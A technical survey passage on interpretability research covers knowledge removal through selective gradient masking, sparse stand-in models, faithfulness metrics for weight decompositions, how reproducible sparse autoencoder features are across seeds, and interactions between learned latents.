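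In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and let the token "California" affect only one coordinate of the residual stream in the middle layers. That coordinate also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed those tokens. They call this absorption. Absorption matters because nobody can label every dangerous text. If the labelled texts establish a region for a subject, the model may also learn unlabelled texts on that subject there.

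Researchers used absorption to remove knowledge from a small model trained on children's stories. They added neurons to the model, routed material from stories that mention forests or trees into them, and deleted them after training. When only some of those stories were labelled, this worked better than removing the labelled stories from the training data. The researchers later applied the method to a model with 700 million parameters.

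Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method under the name selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every block for the unwanted subject and treat the training texts in three ways:

| Label | What happens in training |
|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | Only the reserved weights change |
| Other subjects | The reserved weights are switched off, so the rest learn to work without them |
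| Uncertain | The whole model trains as usual |

Suppose training on a biology text would change a general weight by −0.04 and a reserved one by −0.02. SGTM discards the first change and makes the second. After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero. The earlier method blocked gradients as they passed back through the network, which also distorted the changes to other weights.

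Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They compared it with a model trained without the biology articles, and with another trained without the medicine, chemistry and earth science articles as well. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model, as intended. It needed about 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance.

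The knowledge was also hard to restore. The researchers trained each model on biology until it was as good as one that had never lost the subject. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens, the same as the strictly filtered one. A model treated with RMU, a method that disrupts knowledge after training, needed only 13 million. Slow relearning is much better evidence of removal than a drop in test scores, because it suggests that little biology was left in the other weights. In a separate experiment that aimed to remove Spanish, less knowledge of the language leaked into the general weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Those models are tiny, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

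SGTM separates only what the developer names in advance, however. Everything else in the model is as tangled as before.

### The price, and the case for stand-ins

The usual objection to models built from separable parts is that they need more computation or perform worse, and that studying them explains only those models. The extra computation and lost performance vary widely between methods. MONET scores about a point lower on benchmarks and SGTM adds 6 per cent to the computation, but neither makes the network's detailed workings readable. Weight-sparse models come closest to that, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, in training and in use. The team has not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and doesn't expect the approach ever to produce a frontier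 model. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra computation "a terrible cost" and describes having to train new models as a downside he accepts to get clean circuits.

He replies to the second half that a small readable model could stand in for a large unreadable one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. In one sparse model, they found the channel for the type of quotation mark, switched its value from double to single, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

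These tests and the bracket mistake suggest that sparse and dense models sometimes solve a problem in the same way. But the problems are very simple, and each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. A stand-in of this kind therefore raises the same question of faithfulness as an SAE or a transcoder. The researchers hope to build stand-ins for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, where misjudging faithfulness would have serious consequences.

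Whatever the answer, stand-ins can at least be used to test decomposition methods, because researchers who know a model's parts can check whether a method finds them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a five-layer model for this purpose and trained it on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only eight are active on any token. A language model described the neurons, and its descriptions predicted with 87 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would be active on new text. The accuracy was 61 per cent for a dense model with the same prediction loss and an eighth as many neurons, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

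Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer and compared their latents with the real neurons. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction, the closest transcoder latent to each neuron scored 0.71 on average, and the closest SAE latent scored 0.47. Neither method recovered the neurons exactly, even though the researchers gave both an unusual advantage by setting the correct number of latents and the correct number active at once.

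## Whether a decomposition matches the model and is the only one that does

Korznikov and colleagues could compare latents with real neurons because they had built a model whose parts they knew. Researchers don't know the parts of an ordinary language model in advance, so they have to judge a decomposition indirectly, by checking how well it reproduces what the model computes and whether a different decomposition would do just as well.

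### Four ways to measure a match

Reconstruction error, the squared distance between an activation and the decomposition's version of it, is easy to compute but gives every direction equal weight. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and later layers read only the first coordinate. The reconstruction (3, 2) has an error of 4 but does not affect those layers. The reconstruction (2, 4) has an error of only 1 but lowers the value they read by a third.

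To avoid this problem, researchers put the reconstruction back into the model and measure the rise in loss on real text. But two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions. Suppose the original model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the decomposed model gives them 0.4 and 0.6, and each token comes next half the time. Both models then have an average loss of about 0.71.

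KL divergence detects the difference because it compares the two sets of probabilities directly:

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the original model's probability for token i, and qᵢ is the decomposed model's. The result is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. In this example it is 0.08.

"Pretraining compute recovered" expresses a decomposed model's loss as the share of the original model's training compute needed to reach the same loss. If the decomposed model predicts only as well as the original did a tenth of the way through training, it has recovered 10 per cent. This is a harsh measure because loss falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly towards the end, so a slightly higher loss can mean a much lower percentage.

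A good score on these measures is necessary for a faithful decomposition but doesn't prove that it is one.

### How well VPD reproduces its model

The table shows Bushnaq and colleagues' results from testing VPD, their method for splitting weight matrices into subcomponents, on a 67-million-parameter model. Every row except the original model's leaves out the remainder Δ, the part of each matrix that the subcomponents don't account for.

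| What stays switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed subcomponents, with the others masked at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each one scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

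The near-perfect match with all subcomponents on is weak evidence, because any set of parts that add up to the weights would match equally well. The rows below it test whether VPD identifies the right subcomponents for each token. Keeping only subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the loss by 0.23, so the probability of the correct next token fell, on a geometric average, to about four-fifths of its previous value.

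The model predicts better with random masks than with the needed subcomponents alone. Random masks leave a subcomponent rated completely unneeded at half strength on average, and such subcomponents evidently still contribute something. VPD's training also included random masks but not the needed-only test. Subcomponents that cancel each other out can pass that test without capturing the model's computation.

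The results are much worse when an optimiser searches for the most damaging masks. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. After 160 steps, the masked model does worse than a model that gives all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, which would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8 (the natural logarithm of 50,277).

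How much this matters depends on what the decomposition is used for. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of erasing a model's knowledge of biology by masking the subcomponents that matter only for biology. That mask is very unlikely to exploit noise in the rest of the model. They concede that the supposedly inactive parts contribute slightly to the output, so a description that omits them is mostly but not completely faithful. This seems a sensible standard for editing, but it is less clear that it is enough for combining explanations of single texts into an account of the whole model, which is the main reason for using adversarial masks.

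One of their examples shows how an easy test can mislead. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. When the researchers ablated the second attention layer's output subcomponents at "v", the probability fell to 0.015, so this layer is essential to the prediction. They then made the same ablation in an attribution graph of 158 subcomponents. When they masked everything outside the graph adversarially, the probability fell to 0.021, in line with the real model. When they instead removed everything outside the graph as far as its importance allowed, the probability stayed at about 1, which would wrongly suggest that the layer doesn't matter.

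Comparisons with other methods are difficult because few researchers report pretraining compute recovered. The only other figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10 per cent, from 2024, for a TopK SAE with 16 million latents in a single layer of GPT-4. VPD's 8 to 27 per cent looks better because it applies to all four layers of its model at once, but they caution that the comparison assumes both models were about equally close to the most efficient use of their training compute. Training a model far past that point nearly flattens the end of its loss curve, so a tiny rise in loss greatly reduces the share of compute recovered. GPT-4 is also far larger than VPD's model, and VPD's score at that size is unknown.

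### A closer comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders on the same model. They replaced all four MLP layers at once, using either a separate transcoder for each layer or cross-layer transcoders, and measured how much the loss rose. Because VPD's subcomponents and the transcoders' latents are different kinds of object, they counted active parts in three ways: per module, per MLP layer and by the number of parameters involved. At the same sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did, whichever way active parts were counted.

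This comparison favours VPD because VPD is trained to reproduce the model's output. Transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each layer's activations, including details that may not affect the output. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders to match the output too, and VPD no longer had a clear lead.

The new transcoders had a different weakness. Researchers can run them inside a model in several ways. They can give each transcoder the original model's activations, give it activations that already contain errors from the transcoders in earlier layers, or replace only one layer at a time. The table shows the rise in loss when the researchers tested the separate-layer transcoders the way they had trained them and when they tested them a different way.

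| Decomposition | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5, with errors passed on |
| Transcoders trained with errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2, on the original activations |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, with all four inserted |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 in all three tests | |

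If a transcoder in the third layer learns to correct the errors of one in the second, it will apply the same corrections when there are no errors, so its function differs from that of the original MLP. This explains the second row and is good evidence that those transcoders are not faithful, even though they predict well under the conditions they were trained in. Bushnaq and colleagues think VPD has somewhat larger losses in the matched tests because it doesn't learn such corrections.

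Part of VPD's stability may come from its training conditions. Its training masks a random selection of the weight matrices at each step, so it covers conditions much like those in all three tests, while each transcoder was trained under only one. A transcoder trained on a mixture of the three might also be stable, but the comparison doesn't include one. VPD also trained on more data, about 13 billion tokens over 400,000 steps, compared with 500 million tokens for each transcoder.

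A language model with known mechanisms would allow a more decisive test. Researchers could train every method on it with the same amount of data, then use each decomposition to predict the effects of ablations chosen by someone else. The decomposition that best matches the real mechanisms, and not just the output under familiar masks, should predict those effects best. So far, parameter decomposition has recovered known mechanisms only in toy models. The sparse models that Korznikov and colleagues built would be a natural next step.

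### When the parts depend on the size of the dictionary

Even a perfect score on such a test might not single out one decomposition, because several could match the model equally well. The clearest warning is feature splitting, where the latents researchers find often depend on how many they ask for. It isn't obvious whether the broad latents or the narrower ones are right.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a dictionary with one latent for words starting with L and another for "lion". The "lion" latent can keep the general one inactive on "lion", even though the word starts with L. A researcher who saw the general latent respond to "lamp", "letter" and "lemon" would label it correctly for those words but not suspect the exception.

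The sparsity penalty can produce this result even when the model represents the two things separately. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" as (1, 0) and "lion" as (0, 1), so that the activation on the word "lion" is (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions must set both latents to 1 to reconstruct that activation, which gives an L1 total of 2. If the second latent points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can reconstruct the activation by itself with a value of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct "lion" and the other L words exactly, but training favours the second because its penalty is lower, even though the first matches the model.

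Dictionary entries can also break down further. In a 2025 paper separate from the one on ITDA, Leask and colleagues argued that SAE latents are not canonical units, meaning they are not the one natural set of parts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument: latents vary with the size of the dictionary, and researchers can merge latents from different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose add that a "meta-SAE", a second SAE that takes the first one's latents as its data, can split them into more specific features. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge might combine a direction for bridges with one for San Francisco. That latent could still be useful, but it would not be the smallest unit of the model's knowledge.

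### Training again from a different random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If the model had one natural set of features and SAEs found it, SAEs with different seeds should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training two SAEs with different seeds on the same MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

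The latents have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other and maximizes the average similarity. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder directions as when matched by decoder directions, and if both cosines were at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees.

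Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Training more SAEs reduced the share of latents without a counterpart, but only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. The curve the researchers fitted to this decline levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unique however many SAEs they trained.

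The unmatched latents were less interpretable on average, but some had clear meanings, so researchers could not simply discard them all. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at distinguishing texts that activate it from texts that don't. The latent paired with it in the other SAE pointed in a nearly unrelated direction, with a similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE can therefore miss features that another SAE finds in the same activations.

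Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the choice between two seeds, at several layers and levels of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose note that previous studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs, had found more than 90 per cent of latents in common. In their own tests, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. TopK's better reconstructions may therefore come with less reproducible latents.

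Gerasimov and colleagues asked which latents fail to reappear and whether they matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match, meaning a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with that latent's. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. This is well above the 42 per cent for Pythia, but the GPT-2 study used a different model, a layer at a different position and a dictionary half the size, and it required only the decoder directions to match.

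The average combines two groups. Many latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The unstable latents, those that rarely reappeared, were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones, and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. To allow for the difference in frequency, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Even then, removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, which suggests that the stable latents contribute most to both, at least in this model.

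The directions of the unstable latents changed from one SAE to the next but fell mostly within the same region of activation space, so these latents aren't simply noise. This can happen when activations spread evenly in all directions within a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The two SAEs work equally well, but none of their latents match, because the closest pairs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5. In such a case, the activations do lie in the plane, but the choice of directions within it is arbitrary.

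This explanation is plausible, but the shared region Gerasimov and colleagues found is large. By their measure, it has about 60 to 65 per cent as many effective dimensions as the whole activation space, so finding the same region repeatedly is much less informative than finding the same directions. To make dictionaries more reproducible, they also pooled latents from several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear, and trained briefly from there. The result reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary, but pooling can't show that the stable latents are the ones the model uses.

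### What theorists have proved

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly without recovering any of the true features. They assume that each activation is a weighted sum of fixed feature directions, that the weights are never negative, and that on average no more than one feature is active at a time. They omit the encoder and decoder biases and, in their main analysis, consider only reconstruction error.

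For example, suppose two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are never active together, and an SAE has three latents that read and write the directions (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). When the first feature is active, the first two latents have a value of 0.71 and the third is zero. The decoder adds (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, −0.5) and gets (1, 0). When the second feature is active, the first and third latents give (0, 1) in the same way. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but no single latent reconstructs either feature.

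An L1 penalty would correct this mistake, because the wrong latents' values always add up to 1.41, while a single correct latent would have a value of only 1. In the "lion" example, the same penalty caused the mistake. Sparsity therefore favors the true features when they occur separately, but favors incorrect ones when one true feature always implies another.

Tang and colleagues also show that training can get stuck at what they call a spurious minimum. Suppose there are the same two features and two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. Latent 1 has a value of 1 for either feature and writes (0.5, 0.5), and latent 2 never activates. The squared error is 0.5 for each feature, whereas a correct dictionary would have none. As long as latent 1 responds to both features, adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the error. Training can then stop with one polysemantic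 latent and one useless one. Their remedy, feature anchoring, ties some latents to known directions. They report that it recovers features much better, but researchers must get those directions from another source.

By contrast, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a suitable training algorithm can recover every feature. They too assume that each activation is a sum of fixed features with non-negative weights, and that a limited number of features are active on each token. Features can outnumber dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis requires, as long as their number grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of dimensions. The proof also relies on other conditions on the data.

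Their algorithm adjusts the biases that Tang and colleagues leave out. A latent's bias determines how strong its input must be to activate it, and the algorithm changes this threshold during training to keep latents from activating too often or not at all. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, a more elaborate version, which sets different target activation frequencies for different groups of latents, gave more consistent features than the methods they compared it with. The proof covers only the simpler version, on artificial data.

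The two results are compatible. Many dictionaries can fit the same activations, but a well-designed algorithm can still find the correct one if the activations have the right structure. Both papers assume, however, that there is a list of true features to find. The guarantee doesn't apply if a real model's activations don't consist of such features, and an algorithm that returned the same dictionary every time wouldn't prove that they do.

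### Do larger and repeated VPD runs agree?

VPD should be less prone to splitting, because masks that switched on several narrow copies of one mechanism at once would make the output too large. To check this, Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, the same, twice and four times as many available subcomponents as in their main decomposition, from about 19,000 to 156,000. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. (The figure of about 10,000 for the main decomposition uses a looser definition of "in use".) In the transcoders, by contrast, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

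This is strong evidence that VPD doesn't produce more parts just because it has room for them, at least in a model of this size. It doesn't show that the four runs found the same parts. To test this, the researchers compared writing directions and counted how many in a smaller run had more than one match (a cosine above 0.5) in a larger run. For separate-layer transcoders, 57 per cent of the latents in a dictionary of about 4,000 had more than one match in a dictionary of about 32,000. Between the smallest and largest VPD runs, the figure was 2.7 per cent.

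The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a subcomponent with no match counts as unsplit, and subcomponents from different VPD runs tend not to match closely. When the researchers repeated VPD with different seeds and paired each subcomponent with its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

| What they compared across seeds | Average similarity to the closest match |
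|---|---|
| VPD reading directions (V) | 0.52 |
| VPD writing directions (U) | 0.48 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Separate-layer transcoders, normal training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, normal training | 0.61 |
| Separate-layer transcoders trained on the output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the output | 0.35 |

Before training, the closest VPD directions had an average similarity of 0.13, so the runs agree far more than chance would predict. But whole subcomponents have a low similarity because each is a rank-one matrix, and the similarity of two such matrices is the similarity of their reading directions times that of their writing directions. If both similarities are 0.5, the whole subcomponents have a similarity of 0.25.

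Transcoders are much more consistent when they learn to reproduce each layer's activations than when they learn only the final output. This is probably because many different internal changes can leave the output the same, so matching the output constrains the parts less. VPD is also trained to match the output, which may explain much of its inconsistency. Training it to reproduce internal activations might help, but Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this because some activations may be noise from superposition that the model never uses.

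A method can also be consistent without being faithful to the model. Normally trained transcoders agree well across seeds, but their latents split as the dictionary grows, and they reproduce this model's output less well than VPD does at the same sparsity. In the extreme case, a method that always divided a weight matrix by rows would give identical parts every time, whether or not the model used the rows separately.

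### Whether there has to be one right answer

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition. Neural networks train well partly because many different settings of their weights work, and there may likewise be many equally simple sets of components that are all faithful to the model. Paulo and Belrose take a similar view of SAEs. They describe an SAE's latents as a practical way of dividing activation space into categories, which researchers can then divide further.

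On this view, asking which set of latents the model "truly" uses may be like asking whether 12 is truly 3 × 4 or 2 × 6. Both factorisations are correct, and which one is convenient depends on the problem. Likewise, a decomposition can help someone steer a model, edit it or find an error even if others would work too.

This reply works less well for the most ambitious safety uses. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and then verify a statement such as "this model will never lie". If another seed produces interpretable features missing from the first list, that list was incomplete and could have missed a feature relevant to lying. Someone making such a claim would need good reason to think that every acceptable list leads to the same verdict, even if the list isn't unique.

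To test whether the differences between decompositions matter, researchers could train many decompositions of one model, keep those that match it equally well under the same random and adversarial tests, and use each to predict the effects of new interventions, such as removing a fact, weakening a skill or suppressing a particular answer. If the predictions agreed and proved correct, the decompositions would differ mostly in notation. If the predictions disagreed, at least some of the decompositions would be wrong about how the model works, despite having passed the usual tests. Repeating the experiment on a model with known parts would also show whether training longer, or on more data, brings the decompositions closer to those parts or only closer to one another.

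## Whether the parts are independent

Even a decomposition that matched a model perfectly would be of limited use if researchers couldn't study its parts one at a time. Most methods therefore offer some kind of independence, but their proponents mean different things by the term.

| Method | What its proponents claim | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | One component's value gives no information about the others (statistical) | Whether removing one changes what the others do |
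| Sparse autoencoders | A latent's meaning doesn't depend on which others are active | Whether latents appear together or interact in later layers |
| Attribution graphs | No independence, since the edges show parts affecting each other | Effects that pass through the frozen attention patterns and scaling factors |
| VPD | Any combination of the parts that an input doesn't need can go (causal) | How the needed parts affect each other |
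| Domain modules, MONET, selective gradient masking | Removing one subject or skill spares the rest (behavioural) | How the parts interact inside the model |

VPD's claim is narrower than it may sound, because the method doesn't limit how the subcomponents needed for the same token affect each other. An average token needs 205 subcomponents, which make about 21,000 pairs.

### How often latents are active together

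A common measure of statistical dependence between two latents is the phi coefficient. If A is active on a share p_A of tokens, B on a share p_B, and both on a share p_AB, then

φ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √(p_A (1 − p_A) p_B (1 − p_B))

The φ coefficient of two latents is 0 if they are active together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they are always active on the same tokens. If one latent is active on 10 per cent of tokens, another on 20 per cent, and both on 8 per cent, compared with the 2 per cent expected by chance, φ is 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.5.

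*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) measured φ for all 209 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on one layer of GPT-2 Large. The average absolute value was 0.00227, where zero would mean no correlation. This low average can't rule out a great deal of structure, because φ is always small for rare latents that are seldom or never active together. With 64 of 20,480 latents active at a time, the average latent is active on 0.3 per cent of tokens. Two such latents that never appeared together, say one for Python code and one for recipes, would have a φ of only −0.003.

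Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for that structure in a 2024 project on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They found that most latents are independent, but a small fraction form clusters whose members appear together more often than by chance. *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, an account of the same study, reports that the latents in a cluster together map out an interpretable region of activation space, and that some help resolve ambiguous language. In *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, Clarke adds that the clusters become smaller and rarer as the dictionary grows, and suggests that they are characteristic of small SAEs with coarse latents.

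That trend could also arise because a large dictionary lists combinations instead of separating them into parts. It can give a frequent combination its own latent, so that one latent is active where two used to be, which makes the latents look more independent.

Co-occurrence also has structure on a larger scale. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) grouped latents that tend to be active on the same texts into "lobes", one of which was disproportionately active on code and mathematics. A simple classifier could predict a latent's lobe from its direction, so latents that are active together also tend to lie in related directions. But code and mathematics often appear in the same documents, so a lobe could reflect this pattern in the data as much as any division in the model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) notes more generally that raw co-activation does not distinguish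 latents that jointly represent one structure from latents for separate concepts that appear together in the data. Latents that are active on nearly everything make the two cases even harder to tell apart.

Statistical dependence can also cause feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested an SAE with four latents on artificial activations made from four perpendicular features. One feature was present 25 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they appeared independently. But when one of the rarer features appeared only alongside the common one, the SAE mixed the two, even though their directions hadn't changed.

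### Training latents to be more distinct

Levinson tried to reduce this kind of blending during training. A small meta-SAE trains alongside the main SAE, which pays a penalty for every decoder direction that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild:

penalty for latent i = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

Here dᵢ is the latent's direction, d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, and σ² sets how close the match must be before the penalty becomes large. The penalty is 1 for a perfect match and nearly 0 for a very poor one.

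The ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", covering both "too hot" and "me too", so amplifying it to steer the model would promote both senses. With the penalty, training produced a separate latent for each sense. Average φ fell by 7.5 per cent, while the squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3 per cent. A stronger penalty made φ rise instead.

The reduction may be smaller than it looks. Four other ordinary SAEs that Levinson trained had an average φ of about 0.00215, and the penalised one's 0.0021 is only about 2 per cent lower. The penalty probably helps a little, since scores for how well descriptions of the latents matched their behaviour also rose, from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

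### Removing two parts at once

Causal independence requires an intervention. Let E(A) be the amount by which removing part A lowers the model's score for the right answer, before the model turns scores into probabilities. The interaction between A and B is the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects:

I(A, B) = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

The numbers in this table are invented.

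| Relationship between A and B | E(A) | E(B) | E(A and B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute separately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Either can replace the other | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither works without the other | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

Removing one part at a time would make interchangeable parts look useless. It would also overcount the effect of parts that need each other, giving a total of 8 points when only 4 could be lost.

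Whether two parts interact depends on the unit of measurement, so a claim that they don't is incomplete unless it names the unit. Suppose the right answer's logit is 3 above that of its only rival, and removing part A or part B reduces this lead by 2, while removing both reduces it by 4. Measured in logits, the interaction is zero. But the probability of the right answer falls from 95 per cent to 73 when either part is removed and to 27 when both are. The separate losses add up to 44 percentage points and the joint loss is 68, so the interaction is 24 percentage points.

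Most decompositions have too many parts to test every pair. Ten thousand parts make about 50 million pairs, and the results can differ from one input to the next. VPD uses random and adversarial masks to look for bad combinations without listing them all.

### How a model compensates for a missing part

Some interaction between parts is built into every transformer. Before each layer, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so removing one contribution makes the remaining ones larger.

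Suppose A writes (3, 0) to the stream and B writes (0, 4). The total, (3, 4), has length 5, and scaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If the right answer's score is the sum of the two coordinates, it is 1.4, of which A contributes 0.6. Without A, the stream is (0, 4), which scales to (0, 1), and the score is 1. Removing A lowers the score by only 0.4 because scaling now raises B's contribution from 0.8 to 1, even though B's output is the same.

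Attention can have a similar effect. A head's attention weights add up to one, so if an ablation stops the head from attending to one token, the other tokens get more weight. If two tokens carry the same information, the output may hardly change.

Later layers may also contain a real backup, a second mechanism that can produce the same answer. The transcoders that learned to correct errors from earlier layers show that components can learn to compensate for errors that are present during training. But those transcoders were replacements for a model's layers, and an ordinary language model rarely trains with parts missing. Any backups it has more likely exist because they are useful on other inputs.

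For these reasons, the effect of a single ablation is a poor guide to how much a part contributed. Attribution graphs avoid part of the problem by freezing attention and scaling, which excludes two of the routes through which parts interact. To find out what happens when a component is removed, a researcher has to let the whole model respond, including its attention and scaling.

### Autoencoders with interaction terms

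In an ordinary SAE, latents can't interact at the layer where the SAE operates. The decoder adds their contributions, so removing two latents subtracts exactly the sum of their separate contributions. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces* (AAAI), argues that this leaves out how concepts combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy next to "birthday" and anxiety next to "diagnosis".

Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, together with two additional parts that take the latents as input. One computes another weighted sum of them. The other is nonlinear, with a term for every pair of latents:

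Σ_{i<j} vᵢ vⱼ zᵢ zⱼ = ½ [(Σᵢ vᵢ zᵢ)² − Σᵢ (vᵢ zᵢ)²]

The right-hand side gives the same result without computing each pair separately. For two latents with values of 2 and 3, and both v's equal to 1, it is ½ (25 − 13) = 6, the same as the product 2 × 3.

The enlarged SAE's reconstruction error was 41.3 per cent lower than an ordinary SAE's. When Claflin put the reconstructions back into the model, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 51.6 per cent lower. Nearly all of the improvement came from the weighted sum, so these figures are not strong evidence that latents interact. The weighted sum alone reduced the KL error by 50.9 per cent. The nonlinear part alone reduced it by 8.6 per cent, and adding it to the weighted sum gained less than one percentage point.

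The SAE's decoder computes a weighted sum of the latents, which contains no interactions. Adding a second weighted sum of the same latents produces another weighted sum. If both parts receive the same latents, as the paper's formulas indicate, a single ordinary decoder could produce the same output. The large gain would then come from differences in training, and only the much smaller nonlinear gain would support the case for interactions.

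Claflin also tested for interactions in the model's output, using texts that were either formal or informal and either emotional or neutral. Changing one learned combination of latents shifted the scores of formal and emotional words in a way that separate effects of formality and emotion didn't explain (p = 0.027). Claflin had selected this combination from 7,500 because it responded strongly to the test texts. The passages that most activated such combinations were mostly punctuation and words like "that", so it is unclear what the combinations represent. The result is suggestive at most, because it comes from one layer of one model and one selected example.

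*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It adds products of two and three latents to the decoder, so that "star" and "coffee" together can add a direction for Starbucks that neither adds alone. If the latents' own directions are s and c, and their product adds p, the reconstruction contains s + c + p. Removing either latent also removes p. Removing both therefore removes s + c + p, while the two separate removals add up to s + c + 2p. The interaction is the difference, −p.

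Across four models with up to about 2 billion parameters, classifiers that used these latents scored about 8 per cent higher on average than classifiers that used ordinary ones. Reconstruction error stayed about the same, which supports the suspicion that Claflin's much larger gain had little to do with interactions. The strength of a learned interaction had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the latents appeared together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents. Statistical dependence is therefore a poor measure of how latents combine. Adding an interaction's direction to the model also pushed its output towards the combined meaning, so the interaction terms are useful for more than reconstructing activations.

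### Interactions between subcomponents

VPD's subcomponents meet at the neurons of the MLP layers. Several of them can feed the same neuron, whose output is not simply the sum of its responses to each. Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how much opportunity this gives subcomponents c and c′ to interact:

I(c, c′) = (Σᵢ |Uᵢc| |Uᵢc′| / Σᵢ Uᵢc²) × (Σₜ |hₜc| |hₜc′| / Σₜ hₜc²)

This quantity differs from the interaction defined above. Uᵢc is the weight from component c to neuron i, and hₜc is c's activation on token t multiplied by its causal importance. The first factor measures whether the two components feed the same neurons, and the second measures whether they matter on the same tokens.

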